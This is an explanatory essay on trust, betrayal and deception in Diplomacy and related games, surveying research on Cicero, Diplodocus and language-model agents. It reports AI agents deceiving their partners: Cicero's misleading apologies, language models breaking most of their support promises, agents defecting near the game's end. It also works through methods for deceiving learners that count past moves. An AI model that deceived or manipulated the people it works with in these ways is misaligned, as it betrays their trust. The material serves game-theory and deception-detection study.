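Sanctions made the agents' promises almost entirely truthful and nearly eliminated the profit from breaking them. But an observer who judged a Learned Deviator by its record would think it more than 99% reliable until it broke a promise. The amount it could gain by breaking the promise and its partners' ability to retaliate would give a better warning, and France can calculate both for England without communicating with it.

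The defences are harder to use without communication, because France and England have no contract stating exactly what would break their alliance and may have different ideas of what it covers. The defending agents also never forgive, which would be a poor response to a misread map or a mistaken order. Punishment disadvantages the player who carries it out, and Bachrach and Kramár warn that agents may stop sanctioning for this reason, which could gradually erode cooperation. They suggest that repeated games with the same opponents, or tracking reputations, might help.

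People may also be less honest with players who they think won't retaliate. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games between people and Cicero and asked the people to mark their own lies. They marked 273 of about 5,150 messages to Cicero (5.3%) and 45 of about 2,280 messages to each other (2.0%). The researchers attribute the difference to people believing that Cicero did not hold grudges. The evidence is mixed, however. A program that compared promises with orders found broken commitments in 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other, though only about half of the breaches it reported were real.

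### How often friendships end

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* gives figures for human players from 249 online Diplomacy games with messages. The researchers counted mutual support as friendship, and invading the other player or supporting their enemy as hostility. They left out bounces because they were ambiguous.

Friendships were about five times as likely to turn into enmity as the reverse. A friendship had a 35% chance of ending after two seasons (one game year) of mutual help, and a 23% chance after ten or more. A conflict had a 7% chance of ending in reconciliation after two seasons, and a 5% chance after more than ten. A player that allows for changes of side should therefore expect allies to defect more often than enemies make peace, although it would have to convert these figures into a rate per turn before using them.

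The lower figure for long friendships doesn't prove that helping each other makes players more loyal. Unreliable partners tend to leave early, so a larger share of the players in surviving friendships are reliable. These friendships may also include more pairs whose positions never gave them much to gain by attacking each other.

The researchers also looked for warnings in the messages. Players about to betray a friend were unusually positive and planned ahead less than their victims, but a program using such cues identified friendships that would end in betrayal only 57% of the time, against 52% by chance. The program had no information about the game itself, so the study doesn't show how well a tempting position on the board would have predicted the same betrayals.

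An ally's reliability also depends on what they promised. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) measured how often four language models kept their promises when playing France in games of Diplomacy with messages. The models broke 66–76% of their promises to support another player's unit and 60–78% of their promises to join an attack, but only 10–30% of their promises to stay neutral. A player would often have stayed neutral anyway, whereas giving support takes up a unit's turn, so a long record of neutrality is a poor guide to whether a player will send help.

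Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes. General-purpose models often wrote invalid support orders, and the language model judging the promises counted a failure to act as a breach. The sample was also small, at eight games per model.

### Checking an offer before accepting it

An offer of help can create a temptation to betray by persuading a player to leave something undefended. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which Italy falsely told France that it would move its army from Tyrolia to Munich. France believed this and lost Burgundy to Germany, then Marseilles. If France had detected the lie, it could have defended Burgundy.

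Their method checks a proposal by simulating what would happen if each player did or did not follow it. It calculates three values:

- **Bait:** how much the recipient gains by following the proposal instead of its own plan, if the sender is honest.
- **Switch:** how much the recipient loses if it follows the proposal and the sender does something else.
- **Edge:** how much a dishonest sender gains if the recipient follows the proposal instead of its own plan.

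Suppose Germany offers to support a French move from Picardy to Belgium but could attack Burgundy instead. The table shows invented chances of winning.

| | Germany gives the support | Germany attacks Burgundy |
|---|---|---|
| France moves to Belgium | France 20% | France 9%, Germany 22% |
| France follows its own plan | France 15% | Germany 16% |

The bait of 20 − 15 = 5 points makes the offer attractive, the switch of 20 − 9 = 11 makes it dangerous to accept, and the edge of 22 − 16 = 6 makes it profitable to fake. If the edge were zero, Germany would have little reason to make the offer dishonestly.

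Wongkamjan and colleagues used Cicero's value function to estimate these numbers. They trained a classifier on the three values and the message's text, and tested it on 1,000 messages from games between people. The players had marked 80 of the messages as lies.

| Method | Flagged messages that were lies | Lies found |
|---|---|---|
| Three values and message text | 95% | 24% |
| The same, with proposals corrected by hand | 96% | 30% |
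| Earlier neural network | 26% | 17% |
| Language model judging directly | 10% | 55% |
| Language model comparing promised orders with Cicero's predictions | 15% | 7% |

The classifier flagged only 20 messages, and 19 were lies. It missed another 61 lies, 41 of which contained no proposal that the program could turn into orders. Its warnings were therefore very reliable in this test, but a player could not assume that an unflagged message was honest. The language model in the comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, is far weaker than current ones, so its result is weak evidence of what a language model could do now.

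The method wrongly predicted a betrayal only once, when Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. Even an accurate simulation of what a player could gain from betrayal can't show whether the player will go through with it.

The team also tried the method on a larger set of games between people and Cicero. It flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers judged 73% of those deceptive after comparing the promises with the senders' orders.

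The three values don't depend on words, so a silent player could calculate them for an offer made through orders. In an earlier example, Germany supported a move to Belgium that France had not ordered, as a way of asking France to make the move next turn. France could calculate the values before complying. But the comparison does not include a classifier that used the values without the text, so it doesn't show how well they would work alone.

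### When a solo win is within reach

Retaliation deters betrayal only if enough of the game remains. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves this for a game in which players can repeatedly give up some of their own payoff to help another. Helping in the last round brings no later benefit, so a self-interested player refuses. Everyone can foresee this, so a player's choice in the round before can't affect the last one, and the player refuses then too. The same argument applies to every earlier round.

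The argument depends on everyone knowing which round is the last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models played 15 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma without being told when the game would end, and cooperation stayed at about 90% throughout. The payoffs were the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Xu and colleagues use to find coalitions. With these payoffs, if a betrayed partner would never cooperate again, keeping faith is worthwhile only when the chance of another round is at least 50%.

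Players differ in how they act when they know a game is about to end. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in games that included a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth, so its earlier cooperation would not have predicted its last move. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% typically for people. A model's record may also not predict how its successor will behave. Overall cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano.

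Cooperation can also fade before the end. An agent in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) began to exploit its partner slightly in round 9 and did so fully in the final round. Research cited in *SODE* (2026) suggests that people learn to betray earlier as they gain experience of such games, although a few determined cooperators can slow the collapse of cooperation. Other players change little as the end approaches. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a language model contributed less when the game had a fixed length, but almost never reduced its contribution further in the last round. An OpenAI model in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) noted that the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round and still chose to cooperate to build trust.

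Diplomacy usually has no known last turn, but a player close to 18 supply centres can create one by winning. If a betrayal wins the game, nobody can punish it. Even before then, the leader needs less help and has less reason to fear retaliation. Duffy and colleagues found that almost all their language models rated the other powers as more hostile as their own supply centres increased. The Learned Deviators waited until about four fifths of the game had passed before breaking agreements.

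*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* notes that allies often settle for a shared victory, though it is less prestigious than a solo win, but France still needs to recalculate the temptation as England grows. Suppose England has the best record in the earlier example, with five supports, including one under temptation. Taking an empty Brest would gain it 8 points, but England now has 16 centres and would lose only 1 point to French retaliation. An opportunist would attack with probability 0.97, and even the loyal player would do so with probability 0.62. The overall probability of betrayal rises from 26% to 66%, although England has done nothing to deserve less trust. France should keep its unit in Brest and ask whether its own support is helping England to win.

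## When a player stages its moves to mislead

A player who knows that others judge it by its moves can make a false signal, a move that suggests an intention the player does not have. Markus Zijlstra's game against Diplodocus may be an example. As Zijlstra recalled it for Dharna and colleagues, Diplodocus, playing Italy, first moved into one of his Austrian home centres, which people often treat as an act of war in no-press Diplomacy. It then built two fleets, which are little use against Austria's inland centres, and gave supports that served no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took these moves as an offer to work together. Diplodocus attacked as soon as its supports had persuaded him to leave himself a little open.

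This is one expert's recollection of one game, and it doesn't show that Diplodocus represented what Zijlstra believed. Diplodocus searches for orders that score well against the orders it expects from others, and its training kept it close to human play. People use such supports to make peace, so imitation could explain them. Austria's sudden weakness could explain the attack. Diplodocus may also have learned through self-play that supports tend to lead to good positions, without representing why.

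Zijlstra saw something similar in Cicero's messages. When Cicero had made a move that it knew an ally would dislike, it often began the next turn by apologising for not seeing the ally's message in time. Players often forgave it, as long as it did not repeat the excuse. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero learned this from human games, where people often write such things after a silence, but the apology still misled players.

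A false signal that depends on who is watching would be better evidence that a program models beliefs. In *Readable Minds*, a 2026 study of language-model agents playing poker, agents sometimes raised with weak cards regardless of opponent, but only those that remembered earlier hands bluffed because they predicted that their particular opponent would fold.

### A pretended ally

In the earlier example, A was trying to work out whether B was an ally or self-interested. Now suppose B could also be a pretended ally, who supports A exactly as often as a true ally does until betrayal pays. A gives a true ally a prior probability of 0.2, a self-interested player 0.6 and a pretender 0.2. An ally or a pretender gives support with probability 0.71, and a self-interested player with probability 0.09. After two supports:

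true ally: 0.2 × 0.71² = 0.10

self-interested: 0.6 × 0.09² = 0.005

pretender: 0.2 × 0.71² = 0.10

probability of a true ally = 0.10 / 0.205 = 0.49

The table compares this with the original calculation, in which A did not consider pretenders.

| Supports so far | Ally, if A ignores pretenders | True ally | Self-interested | Pretender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
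| 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The probability that the other player is a true ally gets closer to one half with every support but never passes it. Supports can rule out a self-interested player, but a pretender is just as likely to give them as an ally is, so the ratio between the probabilities of those two types doesn't change. If A had given pretenders a prior of only 0.05, the limit would be 0.8. A's initial guess about how common pretenders are therefore matters more than how many supports it has seen.

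Suppose B now gets a chance to betray A profitably, and a pretender, like a self-interested player, would attack with probability 0.67. After two supports, A should expect an attack with probability 0.36. If A ignored the possibility of pretenders, it would estimate the probability at only 0.07.

*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Melanie helps another woman whenever help is needed, planning to exploit her later. Each act really is helpful, so it gives the victim some reason to trust Melanie. The paper argues that the acts are still not fully cooperative, because their purpose is to deceive. B's support also helps A, so A can't identify a pretender by asking whether the support was useful.

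### What can separate a pretender from an ally

As with England and the empty Brest, A can learn more on turns when the other player would gain from betrayal. Suppose a third support comes on such a turn, when a pretender would give it with a probability of only 0.09. The probability that the other player is a true ally then rises from 0.49 to 0.88. On an ordinary turn, a third support would have left that probability just below one half.

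But a patient pretender may pass up a small gain to be trusted with something bigger. If half of all pretenders would wait like this, the third support raises the probability only to 0.64. A can start with small risks and increase them gradually, which exposes impatient pretenders before they can do much harm. The most patient ones will still wait until A has a lot to lose.

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyses a player who must decide whether to trust someone with uncertain motives, when only actions can show reliability. The other person benefits from building a reputation by being useful, but in some situations then benefits from exploiting it.

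A signal can also distinguish a real ally from a pretender if sending it means giving up more than a pretender could hope to get back. In the original example, an attack was worth 3 to B and a support only 1, so B gives up 2 each time it supports A instead of attacking, or 4 over two supports. Faking two supports is worthwhile only if the later attack on an unprepared A will bring more than 7, instead of the usual 3.

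Milgrom and Roberts (1982) show in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that a firm facing several possible competitors may rationally fight the first ones at a loss, because the reputation it gains will keep the others away. In Diplomacy, a successful betrayal can decide the game, so a player pretending to be an ally may be willing to take the loss required for almost any signal it can send with a single unit.

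A may do better to look for moves that make B less able to attack, such as withdrawing armies from the border, because these reduce the danger whether or not B is sincere. But they have to remove the threat completely. Diplodocus's fleets looked peaceful to Zijlstra, yet Diplodocus could still attack him.

### Why a deeper reasoner can mislead a shallower one

A player who considers that another may be pretending has to think about what the other wants it to believe. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) argue in *ℵ-IPOMDP* that a player who can take only a limited number of steps of this reasoning is open to manipulation by anyone who can take more.

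Alon and colleagues number the levels from −1. A level −1 player reacts to what happens without modelling anyone. A level 0 player models others as level −1, and a level 1 player models others as level 0, including their beliefs. To model a level 1 player correctly, a level 0 player would have to model its own reasoning as the level 1 player sees it, including the reasoning it is doing at that moment. Alon and colleagues conclude that this kind of self-reference prevents players from correctly modelling anyone above their own level.

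They say that a policy is deceptive if it meets four conditions:

- It earns the deceiver at least as much as any other policy.
- For some time, the victim thinks a false description of the deceiver is more likely than the true one.
- The false belief leads the victim to act in a way that is worse for the victim and better for the deceiver.
- The deceiver reasons at a deeper level, so the victim can't see through the behaviour.

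Zijlstra's account fits the second and third conditions fairly well, but says nothing about how deeply Diplodocus reasoned.

People are probably often the shallower player. *AVCORP* cites behavioural models in which people mostly reason one or two steps deep. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested language models up to depth 10. Beyond depth 4, Sonnet 4.6 acted one step short of the required depth, while Gemma 4 tended to fail only at depths 9 and 10. These games were designed to measure depth, so the results don't show that either model could reason as deeply about six rivals in Diplomacy.

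Alon and colleagues simulated deception in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver, at level 0, knows of three kinds of sender. One makes random offers. The other two are selfish. They start with offers near zero and raise them when the receiver refuses, as long as they can keep more than a minimum share, 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. The receiver should therefore refuse low offers from a selfish sender but accept any offer from a random one, because refusing won't raise its later offers.

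A level 1 sender exploits this by starting with a fairly generous offer. A selfish sender would almost never do that, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any series of offers, so the low ones don't change the receiver's mind, and the receiver keeps accepting. The sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected if its minimum share was 0.1, and 70% more if it was 0.5.

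The deception works because the receiver believes that random senders exist. In the earlier example, A added a random player to its hypotheses to avoid misreading a B who had left the game. A deceiver can exploit this precaution by imitating a random player.

Their other test is a zero-sum game in which one player chooses a row and the other a column. Only the row player knows which of two games they are playing, and neither sees any payoffs until the end. The table shows what the row player wins and the column player loses.

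| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player who expects random columns prefers the top row in game 1 and the bottom row in game 2. A level 0 column player can use this to work out which game is being played and choose the column where it loses nothing. But a level 1 row player in game 1 starts with the bottom row. The column player takes this as a sign of game 2, chooses left and loses 4 points. The average gap between the two players' rewards was 7 points.

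A level 2 column player recognizes the trick and chooses the right-hand column, which gives it 2 points whenever the row player chooses the bottom row in game 1. The level 1 player can't understand this response, so it treats the response as random error and keeps losing.

### Detecting behaviour that fits no model

A player can notice that something is wrong even if it can't work out what the deceiver is doing. Because Bayes' rule only ranks the hypotheses it is given, Alon and colleagues add a separate check on whether any of them fits:

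1. For each kind of opponent it can model, the player simulates many versions of the game so far.
2. It checks whether the opponent's actual moves look typical of these simulations. In the ultimatum game, it does this by compressing each series of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program. A series of repeated low offers compresses more than a random one.
3. Where it can see its payoffs, it also checks whether its total is within the range that the simulations predict.
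4. It permanently rules out any kind of opponent that fails either check.
5. If no kind is left, it stops acting on its beliefs and switches to a policy that should make deception unprofitable.

In the ultimatum game, this last policy is to refuse every further offer. Refusing hurts the receiver too, just as sanctions against players who break contracts hurt the Diplomacy agents that impose them. But a sender that reasons more deeply can simulate the receiver and will foresee the refusal, so the threat can influence its offers from the start. In the zero-sum game, the player chooses the action with the best worst-case result.

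With one pair of settings, the method reduced the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still pretended to be random, but had to vary its offers and make some generous ones. In the zero-sum game, the level 1 row player noticed that the column player's choices were not typical of level 0. The row player switched to the honest row, the level 2 column player adapted, and both ended up with 0.

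How much the checks helped the receiver depended on the sender and on how strict the checks were. Without checks, a deceived receiver got about 0.1 units a round. Against the sender with the lower minimum share, the best settings doubled this, but some others cut it by more than half. The sender with the higher minimum soon triggered the refusals. The receiver then usually got less than 0.1 units a round, although the sender also lost a lot.

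False alarms were a serious problem. The probability of wrongly accusing an honest random sender was just under one half with the loosest settings and almost 1 with the strictest. A receiver should get about 0.5 units a round from such a sender, but even the loosest checks reduced this to about 0.4. Against the deceiver with the lower minimum share, the receiver gained at most about 0.1 a round, so the method would raise its average income only if it met such deceivers more often than random senders.

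The checks also depend on the deceiver behaving unusually before it does much damage. Alon and colleagues point out that a deceiver must eventually depart from the behaviour it imitates to gain anything. In the ultimatum game it gains a little each round, which gives the receiver time to react, but a pretended ally in Diplomacy can act like a real one for many game years and need only one attack.

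A might catch a pretender who supports it too consistently. A true ally in the example would support A ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, so such a long run should look suspicious. But an ally with no better move would produce the same run. Alon and colleagues also mention that unusual generosity may be preparation for a last-minute betrayal, or may mean that the other player is kinder than expected.

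### Deceiving a player who counts past moves

B can also exploit A's method without waiting for one big betrayal. When A multiplies the probabilities of B's moves, only the number of supports, holds and attacks matters, not their order. Suppose B repeats a cycle of two supports and one attack. In A's original calculation with two hypotheses, the two supports outweigh the attack every time. After five cycles, A is 99% sure that B is an ally, even though B has attacked it five times.

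Giving less weight to old moves helps only partly. If A uses the discount factor of 0.8 from the earlier example, its estimate soon settles into a cycle:

| B's latest move | Probability that B is an ally |
|---|---|
| First support | 0.67 |
| Second support | 0.91 |
| Attack | 0.21 |

A trusts B most just before each attack. If A lowers its guard whenever the probability is above 0.9, it does so only on the turns when B attacks.

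Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, criticise researchers for often testing trust systems for online marketplaces against simple agents that cheat at random. These tests do not show whether a system would withstand someone trying to defeat it. A simple trust score in Diplomacy, such as DipBlue's, also needs to be tested against such an opponent.

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) provides a general theory of how to deceive a learner whose choices depend only on how often its opponent has used each action, either since the beginning or in the last m rounds. In the model, the learner and the deceiver repeat the same game for T rounds. The main example is a learner that always chooses the action that would have earned it the most against the deceiver's past moves.

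They compare deception with the best that a player could do by announcing a fixed policy and keeping to it:

deception bonus = highest total from any sequence of moves − T × highest average from an announced policy

The announced policy may be random, so unpredictability does not count as deception. Noam Brown recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection that the poker program Libratus defeated top professionals in 2017, even though its developers showed them its cards from every hand at the end of each day. Its bluffs still worked against people who could study how it bluffed, whereas B's cycle of supports and attacks would fail as soon as A recognised it.

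In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' examples, the deceiver chooses a or b. The learner can try to match this choice, winning 1 point from the deceiver if it succeeds and losing 1 if it fails. It can also choose a safe action, c, which gives the deceiver nothing and the learner a tiny reward. If the deceiver announces that it will choose a and b equally often, the learner chooses c and the deceiver earns nothing. But suppose the deceiver alternates between b and a:

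| Round | Earlier uses of a and b | Learner's choice | Deceiver's choice | Deceiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | a | b | 1 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | b | a | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | c | b | 0 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | b | a | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 2 | c | b | 0 |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | b | a | 1 |

In round 1 the learner has no moves to learn from, so it chooses a by default. It then plays safe whenever the counts are equal. After each extra b it expects another b, but the deceiver chooses a. The deceiver earns about half a point a round throughout the game, using a pattern that anyone who looked at the order of the moves would spot.

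The bonus can thus grow in proportion to the length of the game even when no single payoff is large. If payoffs are unbounded, the bonus is too. It can also be zero, for example when one action is always best for the learner, so nothing the deceiver does can change the learner's choice.

The best deceptive sequence of moves can be hard to find. An exact method can find it if the deceiver has few actions or the learner remembers only a few moves. When the learner's memory is longer, a faster method guarantees at least half of the best possible total payoff. But against a learner that remembers everything, computing a sequence that guarantees any fixed fraction of the best total is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games. In one example with only five actions, the deceiver needs 12,901 rounds to lure the learner into the one choice that benefits the deceiver. However, a deceiver can do damage without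 the best sequence, as the simple alternation between b and a shows.

The deceiver may not need to know exactly how its opponent learns. Suppose it has a list of possible learning rules, all with limited memory, and a neutral action it can repeat to clear the opponent's memory. It can then try the best deception for each rule and gradually favour the most successful. In a long game, its total payoff is at least about half of what it could have got by knowing the rule from the start.

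Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus in random games, with 500 trials for each setting. It was consistently small in games where the players' interests could overlap and much larger on average in zero-sum games, possibly because players with shared interests can often do well without deception. Allies in Diplomacy have both shared and opposed interests, so the temptation to deceive is likely to grow as their common enemy gets weaker.

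### Learners that are harder to manipulate

A learner can protect itself by checking how well each of its choices has worked. It has low *swap regret* if, over a long game, it could not have scored much more by replacing every use of one action with another. In the cycle of two supports and an attack, A lowers its guard only on turns when B attacks. Staying on guard on those turns would have been better, so A has high swap regret. If A learned from this, it would stop lowering its guard after two supports, however loyal it estimated B to be.

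*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that deception brings no lasting gain against a learner with low swap regret. Over a long game, the other player can earn no more per round than by announcing its best fixed policy. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves a converse, that for any learner without low swap regret, there is a game in which a manipulator's extra gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

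These guarantees are less useful in the games where players most need to judge alliances. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the protection can take a very long time to work, while a Diplomacy player may have only a few turns to learn about an ally. The guarantees also require stronger conditions in games with private information or several moves in sequence, and poker and Avalon have both.

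Extra players can also make manipulation harder. Against a single learner with low regret, a manipulator can always earn at least as much on average as it would by announcing its best policy. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners where this is not true.

A player who tests others to learn about them should also keep each test secret until it has carried it out. Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026), in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, studied a player that makes small random changes to its own actions to see how they affect its results. Its opponent gets a noisy hint of each change and adjusts its own action at the same time, so the player wrongly attributes the combined effect to its own change. The hints bias its estimates in the same way every round, so further tests don't correct the error, and the player settles on a different action than it would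 have without the leak. In simulations, it learned normally again if it chose a new random change after the leak, or if the hint reached the opponent a round late. Simultaneous orders give Diplomacy players some protection, but if Germany attacks a French unit every spring to see whether England will defend it, England can prepare its response in advance.

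## When the model is wrong: errors, safeguards and tests

A player can also misjudge someone who isn't trying to deceive it. France may leave Brest empty because it wrongly thinks England is an ally, or keep a unit there for years to guard against an attack England would never have made.

### How an observer misreads an honest player

A common mistake is to assume that other players reason as the observer does. Suppose France attacks whenever it has a three-to-one advantage, and expects England to do the same. Goodman and Lucas (2020) explain the consequences of such an error in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* If England instead waits for ten to one, France will defend more than it needs to. If England attacks at two to one, France's defences won't deter it. In their two-player war game, a program facing a rival that attacked only at ten to one won 49.0% of its games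 when it modelled the rival as a copy of itself, and 56.6% when it used the correct model.

A program that has trained only with copies of itself has a related problem, as DORA's poor results with unfamiliar players showed. Suppose its copies never order convoys to Switzerland. Its models might give such an order a probability of 0.0002 from an ally and 0.0006 from a rival, because their training included no examples of it. When a person gives this order, which is the usual way to offer peace, the program divides the odds of an alliance by three.

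An observer can also expect too much or too little consistency. In the example of A and B, one support raises the probability of alliance from 0.2 to 0.93 if A sets β at 2. But if B is careless, with a true β of 0.2, the correct probability is 0.28. Albrecht and Stone note that some methods even assume that a player always does the same thing in the same situation, which leaves no room for mistakes or deliberate randomness.

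Evidence can go out of date without anyone being dishonest. England may have supported France for four years because both feared Germany. Once Germany is down to one supply centre, England no longer has that reason to help, but a model that assumes fixed behaviour will still count all those supports.

Moves that depend on each other can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose B decides once that supporting A is its best defence, then gives the same order for five turns without reconsidering. If A treats these as five separate choices, it reaches a probability of 0.9999, when B's single decision justifies only about 0.66.

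The same mistake can also hide a pattern. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors in a fixed cycle. An observer who only counts the moves will find a third of each and conclude that the player is choosing at random, although every move is predictable.

### When to act on a reading

A probability of alliance isn't enough to tell A whether to lower its guard, because the decision also depends on the stakes. Suppose that trusting B gains A an amount G if B is an ally and costs it L if B is not, while staying on guard gains and costs nothing. If p is the probability that B is an ally, the average result of trusting is:

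p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is positive only if:

p > L / (G + L)

If G is 1 and L is 3, the threshold is 0.75. The table applies it to three results from the earlier examples.

| Evidence | Probability that B is an ally | Average result of trusting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One support | 0.66 | −0.36 | Stay on guard |
| Two supports | 0.94 | +0.76 | Trust |
| Two supports, if B may be a pretended ally | 0.49 | −1.04 | Stay on guard |

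B made the same moves in the last two rows, so the decision depends entirely on whether A considered pretenders. In the last row, B's support on ordinary turns would not justify trusting B at these stakes, however often B gave it. But one more support, on a turn when B would have gained from betrayal, raised the probability to 0.88, which is enough to justify trust.

A can also lower the threshold by reducing L relative to G. If A can keep a unit close enough to limit its loss to 1 without giving up any of the gain, the threshold falls to 0.5 and one support is enough. Halving both the loss and the gain would leave the threshold unchanged, because it depends only on the ratio of L to G.

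The rule assumes that any player who isn't an ally will certainly cause a loss. If A loses only when B attacks, the rule should use the probability that B won't attack. After one support, this is about 0.75, right at the threshold. But that estimate comes from B's behaviour while A was on guard, and B will be more tempted to attack once A stops guarding.

A should also allow for the possibility that its model is wrong. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that its model of B is useless, in which case it would go back to its starting probability of 0.2. Two supports then give:

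0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.72

This is just below the threshold, so A should wait for more evidence.

### How false suspicion confirms itself

Suppose France and England are both peaceful, and each thinks there is a 0.80 probability that the other is an ally. Each guards their shared border whenever its estimate is below 0.75. Both believe that, each turn, an ally sends a unit to the border with probability 0.10 and a rival does so with probability 0.40. So seeing a unit there divides the odds of alliance by four, and seeing none multiplies them by 1.5.

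On the first turn, France happens to send a unit to the border for a reason that has nothing to do with England.

| Turn | France | England | England's estimate that France is an ally | France's estimate that England is an ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | At the border | Elsewhere | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 2 | Elsewhere | At the border | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | At the border | At the border | 0.27 | 0.27 |
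| 4 | At the border | At the border | 0.09 | 0.09 |

After four turns, each player is almost certain that the other is a rival, although neither has attacked and France withdrew its unit on the second turn. Mahadew and Shock's programs fell into a similar spiral when each treated the other's accidents as hostile.

The mistake is in the figure of 0.10, which describes an ally with nothing to fear, because a worried ally also guards its border. If France assumed that a worried ally would guard as often as a rival, it would learn nothing from England's unit on turn 2 and would stay away from the border. England's estimate would then rise to 0.60, 0.69 and 0.77, and England would stop guarding on turn 5. So the guarding can end even if only one of the two players considers how its own moves look to the other.

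Wrongful suspicion is also harder to discover than wrongful trust. France learns of its mistake immediately if it leaves Brest empty and England takes it, but if it always guards Brest, it never finds out that England would have left it alone. A player that reviews its past games will therefore notice the betrayals but not the alliances it missed, and may conclude that it should have been more suspicious. The missed alliances still hurt its results, just as constant suspicion reduced the paranoid poker player's winnings by more than a third. France can get some of the missing evidence at lower risk by leaving something less valuable than Brest undefended.

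### When a model of the other player helps

Nashed and Zilberstein (2022), in *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains*, point out that research on opponent modelling almost always assumes that better predictions lead to better play, but that many studies don't test this. They recommend judging a model by the results of the whole system that uses it.

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, a paper by Petran and Edelkamp for a conference in May 2027, compares two versions of a learning program in a two-player game. The players are programs that race to collect food on a grid, and each sees only the squares near it. One version of the learning program also has a model that predicts where its rival is heading. Petran and Edelkamp trained both versions against a greedy rival that goes for the nearest food, then tested them against that rival and two others. One of the new rivals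 picks a piece of food at random and commits to it. The other, a tracker, sees the whole map and tries to be the first to reach the food nearest the learning program.

The table shows how much more food the version with the model collected per game on a map with seven pieces. For the last column, the researchers blanked out the model's predictions after training.

| Rival | How far the programs see | Advantage with the model | With predictions blanked out |
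|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2 squares | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy | 5 squares | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random choice of food | 2 squares | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random choice of food | 5 squares | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | 2 squares | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | 5 squares | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The model helped against the two rivals that were looking for food, but made little difference against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that the tracker targets the learning program itself, so the program already has the target's location. On another map, where food was close together, the model also added little whenever both versions had trained successfully, because a program that lost one piece could easily get another.

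These figures come from the training method that worked well for both versions. With a harder method, the version without the opponent model often learned badly, while the version with it never failed. Much of that advantage remained after the researchers blanked out the predictions, so the model had mainly made training more stable. A program with an opponent model can win more often without understanding its opponent any better during the game. The researchers trained only three copies for each setting, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. Blanking out the predictions also gives the program an input it never saw in training, which may itself make it play worse.

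Diplomacy players can see every unit, but not what the others are planning. If the same reasoning applies, France gains most from modelling England when England could plausibly attack several powers and the board doesn't show which. France gains less once England's fleets are clearly heading for Brest.

Goodman and Lucas had earlier asked how accurate a model needs to be. They compared two planning methods in their war game, giving each only a millisecond or two per decision. Monte Carlo tree search tries many sequences of moves and concentrates on the next move. A rolling horizon evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a plan of up to four actions and keeps the improvements. Each method also had its own round-robin tournament between seven programs that used it and six that followed simple rules. The table shows win rates against a cautious rival that attacks only with a ten-to-one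 advantage, and average win rates in the tournaments.

| What the planner assumes about its rival | Tree search, against the cautious rival | Tree search, tournament | Evolved plans, against the cautious rival | Evolved plans, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks at ten to one (correct for the cautious rival) | 56.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% | 53.9% |
| Attacks at three to one | 51.8% | 51.6% | 48.0% | 51.7% |
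| Never gives a new order | 49.6% | 53.4% | 53.2% | 57.0% |
| Plans as it does | 49.0% | 54.5% | | |

Against the cautious rival, even the wrong model helped tree search a little, but it made evolved plans worse than assuming the rival would do nothing. This is possibly because a plan several actions long can depend on a series of predictions. Planning only one action ahead reduced the damage from a wrong model but didn't remove it.

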